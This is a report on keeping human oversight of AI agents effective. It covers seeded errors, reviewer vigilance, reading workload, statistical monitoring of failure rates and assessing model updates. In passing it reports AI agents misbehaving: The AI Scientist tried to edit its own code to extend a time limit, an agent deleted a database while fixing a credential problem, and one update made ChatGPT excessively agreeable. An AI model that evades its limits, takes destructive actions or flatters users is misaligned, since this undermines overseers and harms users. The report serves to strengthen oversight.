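Short practice sessions can also keep reviewers used to finding errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 test of this by Wolfe and colleagues. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated luggage images, of which 2% contained a weapon, and received no feedback. They also searched ten blocks of 40 images, interspersed among the others, in which half the images contained a weapon and volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right. With these blocks, they missed no larger a share of weapons when 2% of images contained one than when half did.

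False alarms rose too, and volunteers became no better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so the blocks had apparently only made them more willing to report a weapon. Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that the blocks also improved people's ability to tell targets from everything else.

The timing of feedback seems to matter for this method. According to *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, a conference abstract, brief bursts of frequent targets failed on their own, because people became more willing to report a target during each burst and less willing again straight afterwards. The bursts worked better when people got full feedback during them and none in between. Refund reviewers' normal work is already roughly like the periods without feedback, because they seldom hear about a failure they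 missed.

Retraining takes a lot of time, though. Wolfe and colleagues added 400 practice images to 1,000 ordinary ones. At that ratio, a clerk who reads 50 claims a day would need 20 practice claims a day, which would take 100 minutes at five minutes each. Chen and Howe add that the benefit wears off over a few dozen images, so a weekly session would probably not be enough.

Scattering practice cases through the ordinary work may help reviewers as much as presenting them in a block. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained one. Half of the students also saw 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among the others. The other half saw a block of 50 extra displays halfway through. Both methods helped the students find more of the rare Ts, with no significant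 rise in false alarms. A follow-up experiment suggested that the scattered targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

The extra targets helped only with targets of the same kind. When students looked for both Ts and Os but the extra targets were all the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. This may be because they looked first at items that resembled the frequent target, as eye tracking in a third experiment showed. They looked at about as many items as before. Their overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, so they still missed about a quarter of targets. Similarly, in an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, showing people a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

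A retailer that seeds only pricing mistakes may therefore not help its reviewers catch forged receipts. It needs to seed each type of failure it cares about, and if it wants 100 seeds per type for a usable estimate, five types need 500 seeds. It can plant more of the types that could cost the most, as long as it calculates a separate catch rate for each type.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are a better use of labour than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and people distinguished images with targets from those without about equally well in both arrangements. Chen and Howe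 advised against a clinical trial, but only seven pairs of first readers took part in each experiment, so a moderate advantage for either arrangement could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Weaknesses of seeded errors

Seeds can make reviewers look better than they are if the retailer copies them from failures that reviewers caught. Suppose half of the agent's failures are easy and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are hard and they catch 10%. The true catch rate is 50%. But 90% of the failures they catch are easy ones, so they would catch 82% of seeds copied from those failures. If the retailer used that 82% to estimate the agent's failure rate, its estimate would be about 40% too low. It would do better to copy failures found in other ways, such as through complaints, fraud investigations or a slow second reading of claims that reviewers had passed.

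Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds. A copied claim might have an odd reference number or a receipt that does not match the customer's usual address. To check for this, the retailer could mix seeds with real past failures and ask a few experienced clerks to tell them apart. If the clerks do much better than chance, the seeds need to be more realistic. Timing can also be a problem. If the retailer plants exactly one seed a day, a reviewer who finds it at ten o'clock can relax until the evening. Giving each place in the queue its own 2% chance of holding a seed solves this.

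Reviewers have more incentive to learn which errors are planted if their pay depends on how many of them they catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output and responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once it is a target.

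A seed could also do real damage if someone acts on it. A reviewer might send money to a real customer after missing a seeded overpayment, or accuse the customer of fraud after catching it. Anthropic avoided this in its experiment with paid testers by changing only the text on the screen. A retailer can avoid it by keeping seeds disconnected from the payment system and revealing them before the reviewer contacts anyone. It should also keep seeds out of the failure log, where they would make the agent appear to fail more often than it does.

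### Returning work to the reviewer

Another way to keep people alert is to have them occasionally do the job themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes intermittent manual control as a well-supported way to prevent complacency in people who monitor automated systems, and presents a computer model of human performance that reproduces the effect. The finding concerns operators who monitor equipment continuously, so it is less certain to apply to people who read one finished case after another.

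For refunds, a reviewer could decide a few claims each day before seeing the agent's decisions. This would preserve the knowledge of the policy that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, and it would stop the agent's answer from influencing the reviewer's. But if reviewers get 1 claim in 500 wrong and the agent gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, the agent will be at fault in only about 1 disagreement in 21. Reviewers who keep finding that the mistake was theirs may learn to defer to the agent. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement from the documents, and managers should tell reviewers about the cases where they were right.

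### Fixes that do not work well

Becker and colleagues list other attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. Most of them would sound sensible in a meeting about refund errors:

| Attempted fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at | No more thorough search and no fewer misses |
| Showing half of the items at a time | No reduction in the prevalence effect |
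| Filming people while they search | More targets found overall, but rare ones still suffered as much |
| Adding a second reader | Mixed results |
| Asking which item looks most like a target | The prevalence effect disappeared, but every clean image produced a false alarm |
| Asking next whether that item really is a target | The prevalence effect returned |

The last two rows are the most interesting for refunds. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious claim in each batch of 50, and someone else could investigate it fully. One needless investigation per batch might be manageable, whereas an airport could not operate with one per suitcase. But if the investigator only glances at the claim and decides that it is probably fine, the original problem returns.

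General training does not seem to be enough either, since simple practice does not overcome complacency. Instructions may help when they change the job, as they may have done for the students whose only task was to back up the air traffic alert. Telling a clerk to be vigilant while also answering complaints is a much weaker instruction.

### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

People may also judge better if they review something more worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, possibly because they read plans carefully and click through commands, though the rejection rates alone don't show this.

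Rejection rates alone cannot establish whether users are catching flawed plans. Suppose 40% of plans are flawed, and users reject 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, for an overall rejection rate of 39%. Users could also reject 39% if only 5% of plans were flawed and they rejected plans without regard to quality. A user may turn down a good plan because they have changed their mind or want a smaller first step. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since the work hasn't started.

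The 3% figure is just as hard to interpret, partly because many commands never reach the user. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let practically any command run without a request, so the remaining requests are not a random sample of commands. Comparing how well people judge plans and commands would require planting flaws in both, then counting how many flaws users catch and how many sound plans and commands they reject. Anthropic's announcement reports such a test only for commands.

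Plans also don't show what the agent does later. Passi and Singh describe how an agent can drift from the user's goal both when it makes a plan and when it carries the plan out. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When some experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nobody could have predicted this from reading a plan to run the experiments. A person who reviews plans still needs an automatic check on the agent's commands, or at least a look at what it changed.

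### More output than anyone can read

Even good reviewers are of limited use if there is more work than they can review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The last column shows how much of the output a person could read in ten hours a week.

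| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2.4% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week could get through at most 40% of the output. Much of it probably doesn't need to be read, since agents produce a lot of intermediate text. But this estimate covers only reading, and checking whether something is correct usually takes longer.

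Agents also do a poor job of signaling which requests are urgent. One engineer complained that they ask for a juice box to be opened as urgently as they ask for help with a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. This sorter has its own catch rate. If it marks a dangerous request as routine, even a careful reviewer may never see it, so managers should send some seeds through the sorter as well as straight to reviewers.

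When there is too much to read, reviewers can sometimes catch more failures by reading faster. Suppose a clerk reads 50 claims a day and catches half of the failures among them. By spending half as long on each claim, the clerk could read 100 and might catch 30%. The clerk would then miss a larger share of the failures but catch a fifth more in total. If the catch rate fell to 20% instead, the clerk would catch fewer than before. Managers can find the better pace by planting known failures among the claims at each pace, then multiplying the share caught by the number of claims read.

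### Two sets of proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues offer the fullest list of remedies for failing oversight of AI agents. They argue for these measures and call for others to evaluate them. The evidence for the main ones varies a lot:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Good support from visual search experiments, mainly for errors of the same type |
| Have reviewers do some work unaided | Support from research on monitoring automation |
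| Run automatic checks before human review | Support from Anthropic's test with planted commands |
| Have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Some support from research on decisions made with AI advice |
| Group related actions into one review | A reasonable inference from research on attention |
| Schedule breaks and rotate tasks | A reasonable inference from research on fatigue |
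| Watch whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | A new proposal with no test yet |
| Keep people who gain from an approval out of the review | An argument about incentives |

There is little or no direct evidence that even the first three measures work for experienced staff who oversee agents over months. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so office users who can turn a measure off may do so, even if it worked in a short experiment.

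They favour combining measures, partly because they fear a second feedback loop besides the one between clean records and lighter checks. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour output that is easy to approve. Asking those same users whether the agent has improved would not reveal the problem, so someone independent has to judge a sample of the approved work.

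Passi and Singh are more concerned with whether reviewers can succeed at all. They argue that effective oversight requires people to understand what a system can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in early enough. A pause button meets none of these requirements if the user cannot tell when to press it. They want developers to link each result to the steps that produced it and give users practical ways to set limits before an agent starts. Organisations that use agents should give reviewers time, training and authority, and secure the right to inspect records after an incident.

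Passi and Singh's laboratory fieldwork is good evidence that the problems exist. The team they followed ran agents on repeatable research tasks and then traced how apparent successes had come about. Passi and Singh did not compare laboratories that adopted their recommendations with others that did not, so we don't know how much each recommendation would raise the catch rate. Some are worth adopting anyway. For example, a refund reviewer who cannot open receipts will not catch forged ones, so giving reviewers access is justified without an experiment.

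### Checking the checkers

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the operator had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip, distracted by her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact.

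Uber had used two operators in each vehicle until about five months earlier. The board found that removing the second one gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard against complacency. A camera inside the vehicle recorded the operator, so Uber could still have noticed the problem, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put two people in each vehicle again.

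The managers would not have needed to watch much. If an operator looks away for a third of every trip, there is less than a 2% chance that ten moments chosen at random will all show her watching the road. A small sample can expose a reviewer's lapses because they are often far more common than the system's failures. Finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds takes tens of thousands of checks, but a supervisor who looks up ten random entries in the retailer's log will almost certainly discover that a clerk approves a third of claims without opening the receipt.

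## Changing limits and checks after a failure or a model update

When a reviewer finds a wrong refund after months of clean ones, the managers have to decide whether the agent has got worse. Even a stable agent sometimes fails, and some of its failures come close together by chance. The managers risk losing a useful agent if they overreact and leaving a worse agent with the same authority if they underreact.

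### Judging a failure by the gap before it

Suppose the agent fails on 1 claim in 10,000, and reviewers read 200 of its 1,000 daily claims and catch half of the failures among them. They should find a failure about every 100 days. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance that reviewers find the next one within t days is 1 − e^(−t/100). That chance is 4.9% for five days, so finding two failures within five days is fairly good evidence of a change. Finding two failures 40 days apart is not, because about a third of gaps would be that short even if nothing had changed.

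A control chart plots such gaps in order and marks the limits that a stable process rarely crosses. JMP's *Rare Event Control Charts* (2024) describes T charts, which plot the time between incidents, and G charts, which plot the number of events between them. A count of checked claims suits the refund agent better, because doubling the reviews would halve the gap in days even if the agent stayed the same. Five days equals 1,000 checked claims.

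Conventional control limits cut off only 0.135% of the distribution at each end. If the expected gap between failures is 100 days, the lower limit would be about three hours, so a chart of these gaps would almost never signal that the agent had got worse. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* therefore recommends G charts for detecting improvement and a plain chart of the failure percentage for detecting deterioration.

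A looser limit causes more false alarms. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025), which concerns pipeline accidents, gives the average number of points before a false alarm as 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm at each point. If that chance is 5%, this agent would have an average of one false alarm per 20 failures, or about one every five and a half years. A firm with 50 such agents would get one about every 40 days.

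### Adding up the evidence

Parakulum and Li (2025) point out in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* that a chart that considers only the latest gap is ineffective against small and moderate changes. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps the earlier evidence. To look for a tenfold rise in failures, the retailer could add 25.6 points to a score for each visible failure and subtract one point for each day, never letting the score fall below zero. If the agent has become ten times worse, a failure is ten times as likely and a clean day is slightly less likely, which gives a ratio between the weights of ln(10)/0.09 = 25.6.

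The managers investigate when the score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 50, two failures within a day raise the alarm, and so do three within about 26 days. The table gives average times for the 100-day agent, starting from a score of zero:

| Rule | Time to a false alarm | Delay if failures become ten times as common | Delay if they become twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap under five days | 5.9 years | 35 days | 19 months |
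| CUSUM, threshold 40 | 2.7 years | 24 days | 9 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 50 | 7.9 years | 32 days | 18 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 75 | 77 years | 48 days | 5.8 years |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 50 does better than the five-day rule in every column, though only slightly in the last. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same choice for monitoring language models, with the threshold set to control false alarms. None of these rules detects a doubled failure rate quickly, because even at that rate the agent produces only one visible failure every 50 days.

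The table's figures also depend on the retailer knowing the normal gap. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) examines charts designed to give a false alarm about every 370 points. When analysts estimated the limits from 30 past gaps, one chart in ten gave a false alarm at least once every 142 points on average. The refund agent would take more than eight years to produce 30 gaps, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that the gap has changed.

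Managers might prefer a measure that changes daily, such as the consistency of the agent's answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost most of its accuracy early in long dialogues. Its consistency rose for a while as accuracy fell, and its slow decline, from 0.79 to 0.64, came long after most of the accuracy was gone. None of the detectors passed the study's tests.

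### Has the agent changed, or the reviewers?

Visible failures become more common if the agent gets worse or if reviewers get better at finding failures. Reviewers may well read more carefully just after a failure, which would make a second one turn up sooner. In this example they already catch half of failures, so better reviewing can at most double the visible rate, and a tenfold rise must also have another cause. If they had been catching only 5%, better reviewing alone could explain a tenfold rise. The opposite error, missing a real increase in failures, is harder to notice because the visible rate stays the same if the agent's failure rate doubles while the catch rate halves.

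Seeded errors help to show whether the agent is failing more often or reviewers are catching more of its failures. Suppose visible failures rise from 5 to 9 per 100,000 checked claims. If the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch has risen from 50% to 90%, the agent's estimated failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. If reviewers still catch 50%, the estimate rises to 1.8 in 10,000, although with so few failures the increase could be chance.

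A quicker method is to give the same reviewers old and recent decisions, shuffled together, without saying which are which. Any change in the reviewers then affects both groups equally. The two periods should be represented by similar claims, including plenty of difficult ones, since a random sample would contain hardly any failures.

Complaints raise the same problem, because they also rise when more people use a system. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex had got worse, but OpenAI's usage and product metrics showed no obvious problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team linked complaints to the hardware that had served each request and ran the same tests across hardware types and software versions. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse and fixed on no single large cause, though it found a bug affecting under 0.25% of sessions.

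### Choosing a response

After a failure, managers can pause the agent, lower the stakes limit, raise the review fraction, or fix the fault and continue. They can also combine these. The right choice depends on how severe the failure was, what caused it and whether anyone can undo the next one:

| Response | Severity | Cause | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The loss was far above the assumed stakes | Unknown, or likely to affect many claims at once | Nobody could undo the next failure |
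| Lower the stakes limit | The loss would be bearable on smaller claims | Specific to large or unusual claims | The retailer can recover from small losses only |
| Raise the review fraction | Moderate | Unknown, but reviewers can recognise the failure | Reviewers can stop the payment in time |
| Fix and continue | Within the assumed stakes | Known, narrow and confirmed by repeated tests | Easy to undo |

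Pausing the agent costs $2,000 a day if clerks take over all 1,000 claims at $2 each. Suppose a new fault makes the agent overpay on 1 claim in 100. Letting it continue costs $500 a day if the claims are worth $50 each and $5,000 a day if they are worth $500 each. The managers should therefore pause it on the $500 claims but could let it keep deciding the $50 ones while they look for the cause.

A pause should also stop the agent from repairing its own damage. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts incidents in which agents try to fix a problem, make it worse and only then bring in people, who have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes. This is a forecast, but the PocketOS agent did make a problem worse when it deleted the database while trying to fix a credential problem.

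Even a failure that looks like chance should lower the stakes limit. If reviewers read every claim for a month and catch half of the failures, one visible failure reduces the limit from $250 to $158, and two reduce it to $119. If the investigation shows that the agent or the claims have changed, the old clean cases no longer apply, and the managers should start a new count.

### Learning from near misses

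A near miss is a case that ended correctly although the agent did something that could easily have made it fail, such as approving a valid claim without opening the receipt. If near misses are 20 times as common as visible failures and rise along with them, counting near misses shortens the expected gap between events from 100 days to five. The CUSUM with a threshold of 50 would then detect a tenfold rise in under two days, but it would also give a false alarm about every five months. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and still keep the delay short.

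The Codex investigation found that when Codex failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This usually produced the right result, but an interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. OpenAI planned measures to limit such risky sequences of edits, which it could do without first finding out how many files had been lost.

Near misses are useful only while they keep roughly the same relationship to failures. If the retailer instructs the agent to open every receipt, that kind of near miss disappears, but the agent may misread forged receipts as often as before. Managers who reward staff for low near-miss counts may get fewer reports rather than fewer near misses.

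### Restoring authority

People's trust can recover within minutes of a fault that nobody has repaired, as it did among the drivers in the simulated car. Managers therefore need a rule for restoring authority that doesn't depend on when they feel confident again, and the stakes limit provides one. If the tolerable loss is five cents per claim and checks catch half of failures, the agent needs 6,000 checked claims without a visible failure for a $50 limit, which takes a month at 200 reviews a day. A $500 limit requires 60,000 such claims, which takes ten months at the same rate.

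If a fault remains and reviewers find a failure every ten days on average, a manager who waits for one clean week will get it after about ten days. A manager who insists on 30 clean days will also get them eventually, after an average of 191 days and about 19 failures. So managers should count all cases since the last repair, not just those since the last failure, and raise the number required with each failure. For a $50 limit, one failure raises the requirement from 6,000 cases to about 9,500, and two raise it to about 12,600.

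A fixed number of cases also gives managers a reason to review them, since skipping reviews delays the return of the higher limit. It protects a good agent too, because managers who lost trust in it after one bad payout have already agreed on what would change their minds.

### Updates that made systems worse

An update can change the agent before anyone sees a failure. In each of these cases from 2025 and 2026, a developer changed a deployed system and made it worse for some users:

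| Change | Went live | Reverted or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| A routing bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| A security change that ran whenever Codex started | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |
| A lower default for how long Claude Code reasons | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
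| A Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| An instruction telling Claude Code to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model excessively agreeable. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The problem was clear within three days. Each part of the update had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination had caused the trouble. OpenAI added tests for excessive agreeableness and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

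Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing bug that at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Two other bugs were active at the same time, each with different symptoms. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company responded with more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on live systems.

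The retailer might also have missed the early stage. Suppose one in ten misrouted requests led to a wrong refund. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, reviewers would have found a failure about every 11 days, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 50 would have taken 37 days on average to raise an alarm, but misrouting peaked after 26 days. At the peak rate of 16%, reviewers would have found more than one failure a day, and the alarm would have come within about two days.

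Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the three changes from spring 2026. The bug that discarded reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. The brevity instruction passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and more of its staff use the version that customers use.

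The longest case is the Codex change found by the user johnzfitch, who reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that it was already live when OpenAI published its investigation and that it stayed unexplained for another ten weeks. Even a thorough investigation that finds no large cause can miss one.

Customers often do not know that anything has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 online model services over more than four months. The tests compared the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words and found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, or about one every 20 months per service tested. Most of the models may have performed just as well afterwards, but a suspected change gives the retailer a date on which to start extra checks. These tests would not have caught the three Claude Code changes, which did not alter the underlying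 model service, so a retailer also needs to test the complete agent it uses.

### How much of the old record still counts

After an update, the retailer can discount the old cases by a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective record = w × old cases + new cases

Suppose the old version had 30,000 checked claims with no visible failure, and the new one has 1,000. With the same tolerable loss and catch rate as before, the weight has a large effect on the stakes limit:

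| Weight on old cases | Effective record | Stakes limit | New clean claims needed for $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full reset) | 1,000 | $8 | 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 7,000 | $58 | 24,000 |
| 0.5 | 16,000 | $133 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 31,000 | $258 | None |

With a weight of 0.2 on the old version's record, the new version could handle $50 claims after one day of full review, compared with six days after a full reset. With a weight of 0.5, it would qualify for $125 claims before deciding any. A higher weight seems natural for a small change, but the brevity instruction was only two sentences long. Discounting also treats the old record as weaker evidence of the same reliability, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the new version is far worse.

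Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, deal with that possibility directly. The assessor states a confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Their method then finds the highest average failure rate consistent with that belief and the new tests. If the retailer knows that the old agent's rate was 1 in 10,000 and reviewers miss nothing, the method gives:

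| New clean claims | Worst-case average rate, c = 90% | Worst-case average rate, c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 7,800 |

Before any tests, even 90% confidence that the new agent is no worse than the old one is nearly worthless, because in the other 10% of cases it might fail on every claim. A thousand claims without a failure rule out most of the disastrous possibilities. The estimated failure rate never falls below the old agent's, however long the clean run, because the assessor has claimed only that the new agent is no worse, not that it is better. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence may be a cautious choice, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse.

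They also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly better. An improvement might turn a very unreliable system into a mildly unreliable one, which testing takes much longer to expose. In one of their examples, 100,000 failure-free tests would give an average failure rate of 1 in 112,000 with the old distribution as the prior, but the worst case consistent with certain improvement is 1 in 38,000.

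### Running both versions on the same claims

In a side-by-side trial, both versions of the agent decide every claim, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Reviewers read only the claims on which the two disagree. If the old version fails on 1 claim in 10,000 and the new one on 1 in 1,000, a trial of 30,000 claims should produce about 33 disagreements, with the new version at fault in about 30. At $2 per claim, reading the disagreements costs $66, compared with $60,000 for reading every claim. Reviewers never see mistakes that both versions make in the same way, but those mistakes don't affect which version is better.

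The trial is much less informative when both versions rarely fail. If the new agent fails on 1 claim in 5,000, the retailer should expect about six failures from it and three from the old one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Model output is also partly random, so the retailer should run the old version twice to learn how often its answers change between runs. An agent that exchanges messages with customers is harder to test this way, because the customer replies to only one version.

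A full reset is the safest choice when the old version is no longer available or the agent has taken on a different task. Discounting takes little work, but the weight is a guess, so discounting works best for adjusting the limit after a trial has ruled out a large decline. The trial has to use the same instructions, software and tools as the live system. To catch the bug that discarded reasoning, it would also have needed to include sessions left idle for more than an hour.
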